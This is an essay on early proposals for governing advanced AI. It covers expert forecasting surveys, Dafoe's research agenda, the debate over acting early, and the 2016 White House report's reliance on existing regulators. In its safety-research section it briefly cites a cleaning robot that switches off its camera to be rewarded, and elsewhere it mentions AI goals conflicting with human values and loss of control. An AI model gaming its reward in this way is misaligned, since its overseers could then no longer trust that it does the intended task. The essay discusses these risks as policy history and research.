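# Early proposals for controlling the societal effects of advanced AI

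## From predicting when advanced AI would arrive to managing its effects

Between 2016 and 2020, government bodies, companies and researchers drew up some of the first detailed proposals for controlling the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on society. An American lawyer proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems. The European Parliament asked for a register of robots, with compulsory insurance. Canada's government told its departments to assess the likely effects of their algorithms before using them. Google and OpenAI wrote rules for themselves, and researchers at Oxford drafted a pledge under which an AI company would give away part of any enormous profits. None of these people knew whether or when advanced AI would arrive, a question that had taken up much of the discussion until then.

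Writers of the period used several overlapping terms. *Advanced AI* meant systems much more capable and general than those of the day, though writers set different thresholds. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, used it for anything "substantially more capable (and dangerous)" than the systems of 2018. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or general AI, is a narrower term for a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Survey researchers preferred *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a new term without the associations of the older ones. *AI governance* covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. AI safety, a related technical field, studies how to build systems that do what their makers intend.

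In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but does not yet know how it will affect society. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so steering it is slow and expensive. In 1905, a city could have planned its streets around something other than the car, but nobody then foresaw the smog and road deaths that would have given it a reason to. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they turned out to be mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (2019), Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte described the same pattern in AI. Its effects emerge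 slowly, as people adapt both the technology and their own behaviour, so governance "often merely aims to mitigate the worst impacts after the fact".

### What the expert surveys found

A dependable date would ease the dilemma by letting lawmakers time their rules. During the 2010s, several groups tried to get one by polling experts. Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the first of the two best-known polls in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people: participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an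 ordinary person. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked for the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The most-cited authors' median for even odds was 2050, so people often give the result as even odds around 2040 to 2050. The sample leaned towards believers in general AI, since people from the AGI conferences, who were committed to building it, supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and only 29 of the hundred top authors answered. The medians also give little weight to a long tail of sceptics. The mean year for even odds was 2081, and one respondent in six ticked "never" for the 90 per cent year. Respondents gave an average probability of 18 per cent to an "existential catastrophe", and the most-cited authors gave 8 per cent.

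The second survey drew on a better sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. This time HLMI meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher bar than performing most professions at a typical standard. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

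A random subset of the researchers instead estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

These two answers cannot both be right. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Full automation in this sense must therefore come no later than HLMI, and a coherent forecast must give it at least as high a probability of arriving by any given year. The researchers instead predicted that it would come 77 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual may have contradicted themselves, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have agreed.

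The forecasts for single jobs show the inconsistency more clearly. Respondents who answered the occupation questions expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. Other respondents expected machines to do everything, including AI research, in 45 years. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The group asked about occupations first dated the automation of four particular jobs, then of one job they expected to be automated especially late, and finally of all jobs together. Anyone who wanted to be consistent would therefore lean towards a late final answer.

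In the same survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had taken it in North America in 74, while seniority and citation counts made no difference. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the survey with 296 researchers in 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They also measured another effect of wording, by asking some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. Asking for the year shortened the expected wait by 57 per cent. The 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had, including a *New York Times* bestseller by an AI, which moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for HLMI barely changed, at 2060 compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were recalculated by the same method.

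A minister could have found support in the 2016 survey for legislating on advanced AI immediately or for leaving it until decades later. The respondents were specialists in machine learning, and no one had been able to check their record on questions like these. But the surveys did establish that a good share of the field took the prospect of advanced AI seriously. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome on the scale of human extinction, and 48 per cent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, while 12 per cent wanted a lower one.

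### Forecasts in 2026

Ten years later, most forecasts give earlier dates, but they disagree as much as before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, collects the main ones. Grace's group repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. Between those two surveys, the median year for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. The old contradiction between the two dates remained, with a gap of 69 years. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's test for AGI is easier to pass than most definitions.

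The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts and experienced forecasters. Its round of April and May 2026 produced a median of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a small group, expects AGI much sooner. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within two years. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group found in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario, and moved the likely arrival of AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032. In November it moved its forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher"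 in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

| Who forecast, and when | What has to arrive | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| A subset of the same researchers, 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |
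| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Lee) | AI that outdoes top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
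| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers so good that a company would sooner keep them than the best human ones | 2027 |

The definitions in the middle column explain only some of the spread. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that practised forecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower progress, while only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and then only slightly. These results count against a habit of pushing dates back, but a test over 18 months cannot confirm a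 date for AGI.

### Puerto Rico, AlphaGo and the new institutes

The survey researchers of the 2010s wanted their predictions of when advanced AI would arrive to inform policy. Grace and colleagues wrote that accurate forecasts would be "invaluable" for preparing society. Meanwhile, other people began preparing without such forecasts.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had set up the year before, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists at a private conference in Puerto Rico. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter gave no date for advanced AI, and a longer document published with it proposed research on the effects of automation on employment,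 liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and how to verify, secure and control AI systems, including very capable ones. Musk gave ten million dollars, and within months the institute had awarded grants to 37 projects. The largest grant funded a new centre for AI policy research under Bostrom. One of the smaller grants went to AI Impacts, Grace's project, for forecasting when advanced AI would arrive.

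In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected that to take another ten years. AlphaGo could only play Go, and its victory was little evidence of when general AI would arrive. But it showed a large audience, including many officials, how quickly experts' expectations could prove wrong.

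New organisations appeared at about the same time. Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory, in December 2015. In 2016 the University of California, Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the University of Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI. The AI Now Institute followed in New York in 2017, focusing on harm from existing systems. The Future of Life Institute held a second conference that year, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on a list of principles. The Future of Humanity Institute had existed since 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, but before 2015 only a handful of people worked full-time on what governments should do about advanced AI.

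### Dafoe's research agenda

In August 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda for the field. He directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute and had written the 2016 survey with four others. He opens the agenda by supposing that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push lasting six to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research. He then asks what laboratories, governments and the public would need to have worked out by then. The questions would be the same whichever year the scenario began. In the abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's CISAC, he described the field as working towards an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

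Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a new city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to the price and strength of steel. It covers what advanced AI could do, in what order and how suddenly its abilities might appear, what computing power, data and talent progress requires, and how hard it is to make such systems safe. *AI politics* corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses with their competing aims. It covers surveillance and unemployment within countries, the treatment of AI as a strategic industry, and above all the danger of a race in which firms or states neglect safety to avoid falling behind. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the city's master plan. It covers which values people would want to pursue, and which institutions could assure powerful parties that they would do better by cooperating. Slides from a later Dafoe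 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term aims into steps that someone could take soon.

The agenda concentrates on extreme risks and lists four: dictatorships that AI makes impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a slow loss of everything people care about as competition forces them to trade it for power. Dafoe did not claim that these were likely. He chose them because markets would probably not deal with them, they needed more lead time, and his readers cared most about the largest stakes. He also said that he was not giving strong advice about what to do first. The document contains hundreds of questions but almost no rules that a parliament could pass, and most of the concrete proposals of those years came from elsewhere.

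### Arguments for acting without a date

Dafoe wanted to start early, building the principles and mechanisms of later governance into institutions "today, while the stakes are relatively low", before any company or country had a great advantage to defend. Waiting also narrows the choice of measures. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events themselves, when there will be time only for hasty and blunt responses. He compares a politician who picks whichever plausible date suits him to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

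Suppose a precaution helps only if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and the chance of this is 10 per cent, Dafoe's figure in 2018. If the precaution works, it is worth taking whenever the harm it would prevent is more than ten times its cost. This calculation requires a probability but no arrival date. Dafoe took his probability from the 2016 survey, while warning in a footnote that such forecasts "should not be regarded as especially reliable". Their unreliability hardly matters for very large harms, because the precaution is worth taking at 2 per cent as well as at 10. It matters much more for expensive measures against moderate harms, where the decision still depends on the forecasts.

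Someone who accepts that preparation will be necessary may still prefer to wait until advanced AI is visibly close. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, replied to this view in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students sitting alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that people who see smoke mostly hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone knows at the same time that leaving is acceptable.

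He argued that AGI will have no such alarm because every sign of its approach will be open to dispute. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention cannot see it coming, others are even less likely to. He also described a conference at which prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far away. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years, they fell silent, then gave two hesitant answers. He concluded that "decades away" often means only "I do not see how to do it". People say it with equal conviction whether the thing is two years off or fifty, so those who say it now will keep saying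 it.

Yudkowsky picked his examples, and one could compile a longer list of inventions that people correctly called distant. He conceded this, but his point was that the two situations feel alike to the people in them. A more serious problem is that his argument against relying on any signs also gives no reason to think AGI is near. It supports steady work from now on but doesn't settle how much.

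He has been right so far that experts would not reach a moment of agreement. In 2026 one group of specialists expects advanced AI in 2027 and another in 2050. But contrary to his prediction, signs of progress did change what people felt free to say and do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the surveyed researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Without waiting for experts to agree on a date, thousands of people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and 28 governments and the European Union met that November at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of such models.

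Officials who understand the technology, reliable tests of what AI systems can do, and methods for making them safe will also be useful whether AGI is three years away or forty. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Investment in research can continue regardless. Retraining and support for workers can follow changes in the labour market as they appear. Because safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for them in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger partly serves as the alarm that Yudkowsky said was missing, provided that governments agree on it before it is met.

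### The danger of ruling too early

The other half of the Collingridge dilemma is an argument against acting early, because a government that acts before it understands the effects may write rules for the wrong thing. In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) read 49 policy documents on AI that governments, international bodies, consultancies and other organisations in Europe and the United States had issued from 2016 to 2018. They found warnings in many of them that over-regulation would hold back innovation or drive it abroad. In 2016, a panel of AI researchers and other scholars convened by Stanford University argued that any attempt to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, since the word has no clear definition and a medical program's risks have little in common with a self-driving car's.

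The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 is a later example. The draft classified systems by their intended purpose, such as hiring or policing, and attached duties to the risky purposes. Models that can serve almost any purpose did not fit this scheme, and the draft had no separate rules for them. Within two years they had become the most important AI products, and legislators had to add new obligations for them during negotiations before the law passed in 2024. A law written in 2016 would presumably have suited these models even less.

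But the episode can support either side. The draft had the wrong target, but it gave legislators something to amend, which a government starting from nothing in 2023 did not have. The objection also applies much more to detailed and binding rules than to research, monitoring or the training of officials. Ulnicane and colleagues noticed that the documents used the objection selectively. The documents cited the technology's uncertainty as a reason against legislation but almost never against codes of ethics, which they supported, although a code can rest on a mistaken picture of the future as easily as a law can.

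The remaining objection is practical. Parson and colleagues reported in 2019 that researchers widely felt a need for early action but had "little knowledge, and even less agreement," about what it should be. Collingridge's own advice, to choose what can be undone, suits that situation better than haste or waiting. A review date in a statute, a pilot scheme or a duty to report is easy to drop if it proves to be aimed at the wrong thing.

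### How far the discussion really turned

The published record partly supports the idea that experts spent decades asking when AI would come and then, around 2015, began to ask what to do about it. AI governance did grow from almost nothing. Ord recalls in the Forethought essay that he did not know what "AI governance" meant when he first met Dafoe, about ten years earlier. By 2026 the field employed hundreds of people. By early 2020 at least 50 countries had written a national AI strategy or were writing one, according to OECD figures that Ulnicane and colleagues cite.

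Concern about the effects of AI is much older, however. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the social consequences of computing in the early 1950s, and computer ethics has had its own journals and conferences since the 1980s. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

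The clearest precedent was a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI, which Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened in 2008 and 2009. One subgroup dealt with the pace of progress and fears of losing control, another with nearer-term disruptions, and a third with ethical and legal questions. Most members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, or any large-scale loss of control. They nonetheless recommended more research on keeping complex systems predictable and on explaining AI to the public. The profession's main association had therefore discussed how to manage AI's effects six years before the Puerto Rico conference, even though it expected no early breakthrough. Unlike the earlier panel, the 2015 effort had money, public attention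 and a set of permanent organisations.

Researchers also continued to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI since 1972, most of them from after 2006. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, polled people at three conferences in the summer of 2018, just as Dafoe was finishing his agenda, because, they wrote, policy-makers needed accurate timelines to prepare properly. The same people often worked on both forecasting and governance. Dafoe helped to write the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and his agenda contains a section on forecasting and an appendix on what makes a forecast useful. The Institute for Law & AI's review of the field, *Advanced AI Governance*, calls charting timelines one of its core aims. Forecasting had become a branch of governance research, used to decide which measures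 were urgent.

Since 2025, dates have again been at the front of the debate. *AI 2027* drew readers far beyond the field, and in November 2026 *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported to an audience of American officials that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that "short timelines" used to mean ten to twenty years, which is what many people who defend "long" timelines now predict. In the same year, Sarma and colleagues were still telling governments to focus on preparing for a range of futures rather than on when AGI will arrive. Researchers had reached that conclusion between 2015 and 2018, but a decade later governments had yet to take the advice. The work on managing AI's effects from the second half of the 2010s did not end the older debate about dates.

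### Present harms and long-term risks

People who wanted to manage AI's effects disagreed about which to address first. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. A month later Kate Crawford, who went on to co-found AI Now, argued in *The New York Times* that fear of a future superintelligence distracted from such discrimination. She added that those who voiced this fear were mostly rich white men, whom existing systems seldom hurt. In a 2016 report quoted by Ulnicane and colleagues, she and Meredith Whittaker urged close attention to "the ways in which these technologies are being applied now" and to whom they benefit.

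Those who put long-term risk first replied that it differed in size and permanence. A court can stop the use of a biased program and compensate its victims, but nobody can reverse human extinction or a dictatorship that no one is able to overthrow. They also thought the subject was neglected, and Dafoe called scholarly attention to it "negligible". Their critics answered that speculation about distant machines can't be checked against evidence, and that it benefits AI companies by making their products seem powerful and delaying regulation. The dispute resumed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded that the harms of AI come from what companies do today, and that talk of powerful digital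 minds hides who is responsible.

The disagreement is partly about how likely the extreme outcomes are and how soon they could come, and partly a result of scholars' training. Parson and colleagues remarked that technical researchers and philosophers are comfortable with speculation and tend to focus on where AI might end up, whereas most other scholars come from disciplines that distrust speculation and keep to what they can observe. They saw a large middle ground that few people studied, where AI stays mostly under human control but still transforms work, politics and the distribution of power. They also suggested that present problems such as bias and unexplained decisions might serve as early warnings of larger ones. If so, many remedies would help with both. For example, a regulator that can inspect credit-scoring programs already has some of the staff and legal powers it would need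 to inspect more dangerous systems.

Researchers can test one part of this dispute, the charge that warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract from more immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in survey experiments with some 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. The experiments measured public opinion, however. Funders have fixed budgets and legislators have limited time, so their attention may well be scarce in the way Crawford feared.

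The labels fit less well than they once did. Ord mentions in the Forethought essay that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI systems already amount to AGI. By the AI Futures Project's dates, the "long term" begins next year. In 2016, most governments still thought it was safely far off, and the White House concluded that October that worries about superhuman general AI should have little bearing on current policy.

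## The White House report of 2016: relying on existing regulators

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, concluded that existing American regulators could manage most of AI's risks by adapting the rules they already had. Later administrations have largely kept to that approach, but have disagreed about how much AI companies must tell the government.

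### How officials prepared the report

In May 2016 the council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including Transportation, Labor and the CIA. Between May and July, the White House science office worked with universities and other partners to hold five public workshops on law, public benefit, emerging topics, safety and economics. More than 2,000 people attended. The office also invited written comments and received 161. Most commenters who addressed regulation opposed broad rules for AI research or practice and wanted agencies to adapt existing rules.

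The report appeared on 12 October with 23 recommendations. Most were for federal agencies to use their existing powers, for example to hire technical experts, release data, fund basic research, or check that programs used for decisions about individuals were accurate and fair. The report did not recommend a new regulator. The subcommittee left the effects on employment to a separate report, which followed in December.

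### The method, applied to cars and drones

Under the subcommittee's method, a regulator starts from a particular product rather than from AI in general. It assesses which risks AI would add to the product and which it would remove, then checks whether existing rules cover the risks and adapts the rules if they do not. Where a new rule would raise costs or delay a useful product, the regulator looks for a way to give the same protection with less cost or delay.

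Self-driving cars were the report's main example. Driver error contributes to most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year, and the subcommittee expected automated cars to eventually prevent most of these deaths. A regulator that considered only the new dangers would keep the cars off the road until they never crashed, and human drivers would keep causing deaths in the meantime. But software also fails in ways that people do not. For example, a good driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, but nobody can write down every such exception for software in advance.

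These rare cases make safety hard to prove. American traffic killed about one person per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37 per cent chance of covering its first 100 million miles without a death, so a record without deaths over that distance is weak evidence of safety. It takes about 300 million miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Reports of minor crashes and near misses would give regulators evidence much sooner. Airlines already shared such reports, but carmakers had no comparable system. The subcommittee recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry to share more data.

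The existing regulator for cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, already set safety standards and could order recalls. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation added a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. It also explained how the agency could limit the burden on innovation by interpreting old rules flexibly and exempting unusual designs for testing.

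The Federal Aviation Administration took a similar approach to drones. A rule in force from August 2016 allowed widespread commercial flights for the first time, but only for drones under 55 pounds, in daylight, at up to 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely. In 2021, new rules allowed flights at night and over people under certain conditions.

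Automated cars were a harder test of relying on existing regulators. From 2021 the federal road safety agency required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and the federal agency later fined the company for incomplete crash reports. Regulators had the powers they needed without a general law on AI, but they used them only after someone was badly hurt.

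The method works less well for a risk that no agency covers. The subcommittee described the AI of its day as a collection of separate problems, each needing its own techniques. Regulating AI product by product suits such a technology. But a single modern language model gives medical advice, writes software and answers questions about viruses. Several agencies may have authority over particular uses of the model, but in 2016 none had authority over its training. The subcommittee explained how to adapt an existing regime but gave no procedure for cases where none existed.

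### Would the same policies be right either way?

The subcommittee wrote about a page on the fear that AI systems might improve themselves until people could no longer control them. It concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the concerns were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term ones.

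If this is right, officials do not need to settle the dispute about superintelligence before they act. Suppose a measure costs *C* and brings ordinary benefits worth *B*. Suppose also that the fears are justified with probability *p*, in which case the measure would prevent a further loss of *L*. The measure is worth taking when *B* + *pL* is greater than *C*. If *B* alone is greater than *C*, and *L* is not negative, the measure is worth taking at any value of *p*. If *B* is smaller than *C*, the decision depends on the question that the subcommittee wanted to set aside.

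| Measure | Case for it from ordinary harms | Effect if the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Strong | The same experts become more valuable |
| Safety research and testing | Strong | More of it is needed, and some of it must be different |
| Monitoring of AI progress | Good, since it costs little | It may give the only warning |
| Funding to speed up AI in general | Strong, in the subcommittee's view | It could bring the danger closer |
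| Licences for developing the most capable systems | Weak or disputed | They could stop a dangerous release |
| Limits on training such systems | Weak | They could give safety researchers time |

Safety research fits the subcommittee's argument best. Its report quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate flaws in AI systems. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, excerpts a submission in which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed research on the same flaw because of its long-term dangers. The flaw spoils a household product and could be disastrous in a much more capable system, so both concerns justify the same research.

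Even here the two concerns lead to different priorities. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, observed that machine learning advances largely by building something and seeing what happens. He thought this approach was useful for existing systems but unacceptable for the final development of superintelligent ones, and he wanted researchers to develop a theory of such machines before anyone ran them. An official who cared only about present products would have had little reason to fund such theoretical work.

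General research funding is a harder case. The subcommittee recommended a steady increase in public and private spending on AI, and quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry was that there would not be enough AI. In a submission that MIRI also excerpted, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled the mathematician I. J. Good's suggestion that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good added that "the sign is uncertain". If the machine's value is negative, *L* is negative too, and faster progress makes matters worse.

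The argument fails for licences and limits on training. These would delay useful products, and preventing ordinary harms may not be enough to justify the delay. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe could reasonably support them, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would not.

In 2016, however, this disagreement had little practical effect. MIRI was among the organisations most worried about superintelligence, yet it recommended against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain and the near-term benefits of AI looked large. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The subcommittee was therefore close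 to right about the policies proposed at the time.

The report's conclusion applied only to the near and medium term. Holdren and Smith, the officials who signed the covering letter, thought it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence before 2036. A footnote cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin tosses. A government relying on the report's argument would need some other way to tell when the near term was ending, early enough to set up a licensing system.

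### Watching for milestones

The subcommittee recommended that its own members keep a list of AI milestones to watch for, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. It also recommended that the government monitor AI in other countries and that companies keep the government informed of their progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon.

Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of milestone on the way to general AI. One was success at broader and less structured work, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several. The third was solving a particular technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might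 quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

President Obama found this kind of monitoring reassuring. In an interview with *Wired* that October, quoted by MIRI, he said it was somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it was decades away, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

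Large language models met two of the three descriptions within about seven years. One kind of model could translate, write programs and answer questions about pictures, and it could apply skills learned in one language to another. But the subcommittee had not tied any action to the milestones, so no agency had to respond. The subcommittee had also warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason.

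### Too timid or too alarmist

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved of the decision to set superintelligence aside but faulted the treatment of nearer problems in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017). A doctor who takes responsibility for a machine's diagnosis needs some explanation of it, and Bundy found no discussion of how to provide one. He also found no discussion of the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collected, and thought the subcommittee had left the hardest questions about jobs and autonomous weapons to others. His criticism about explanation was a little unfair, since the report listed several remedies, including research on models that people can interpret and tests with invented inputs, though it did not require anyone to use them.

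Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the whole report too timid. He objected to its comparison between the promise of AI and the effects of mobile computing. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) argues that the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain are better comparisons. Hibbard expected wealthy people to buy intelligence and use it to become wealthier, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy debates. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

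Hibbard acknowledged that publishing how such systems work could help people build dangerous ones. He proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they already search for nuclear and biological weapons, which would have required a large new surveillance programme. His proposal is therefore another policy that depends on how powerful one expects AI to become.

Before the report appeared, business groups and free-market advocates had warned against discussing such risks at all. By their standard, even the report's one page on superintelligence was alarmist. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed a machine could acquire "a will and consciousness of its own". Nate Soares of MIRI described the concern differently in his submission. A system might pursue the goals in its program very effectively when its makers had intended different ones, and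 it would not need to be conscious to do so.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better argument. He wrote that nobody could quantify the risk of a malevolent AI, so officials should not speak as if it were known to exist, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He feared that alarm would delay benefits such as better screening for autism and treatments based on a patient's genes. But an unmeasured risk may be large or small, and many of the benefits he listed were also forecasts. His argument is stronger against expensive restrictions than against research or monitoring.

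### From the 2020 guidance to the revoked order of 2023

President Trump's first administration kept the 2016 report's method and gave more weight to its last step. In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, sent them guidance on regulating AI in the private sector. Before writing a rule, an agency had to consider whether it was needed, compare the AI system with whatever it would replace, and weigh pilot programs and voluntary standards as alternatives. The office warned against precautions so strict that society would lose the benefits of AI. The guidance did not cover general AI.

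The office told agencies to publish plans by May 2021 listing their powers over AI and any rules they intended to make. Stanford researchers later looked for plans from 41 agencies and found that 36 had published none. Relying on existing regulators depends on their examining their own powers, and most had not visibly done so even when told to.

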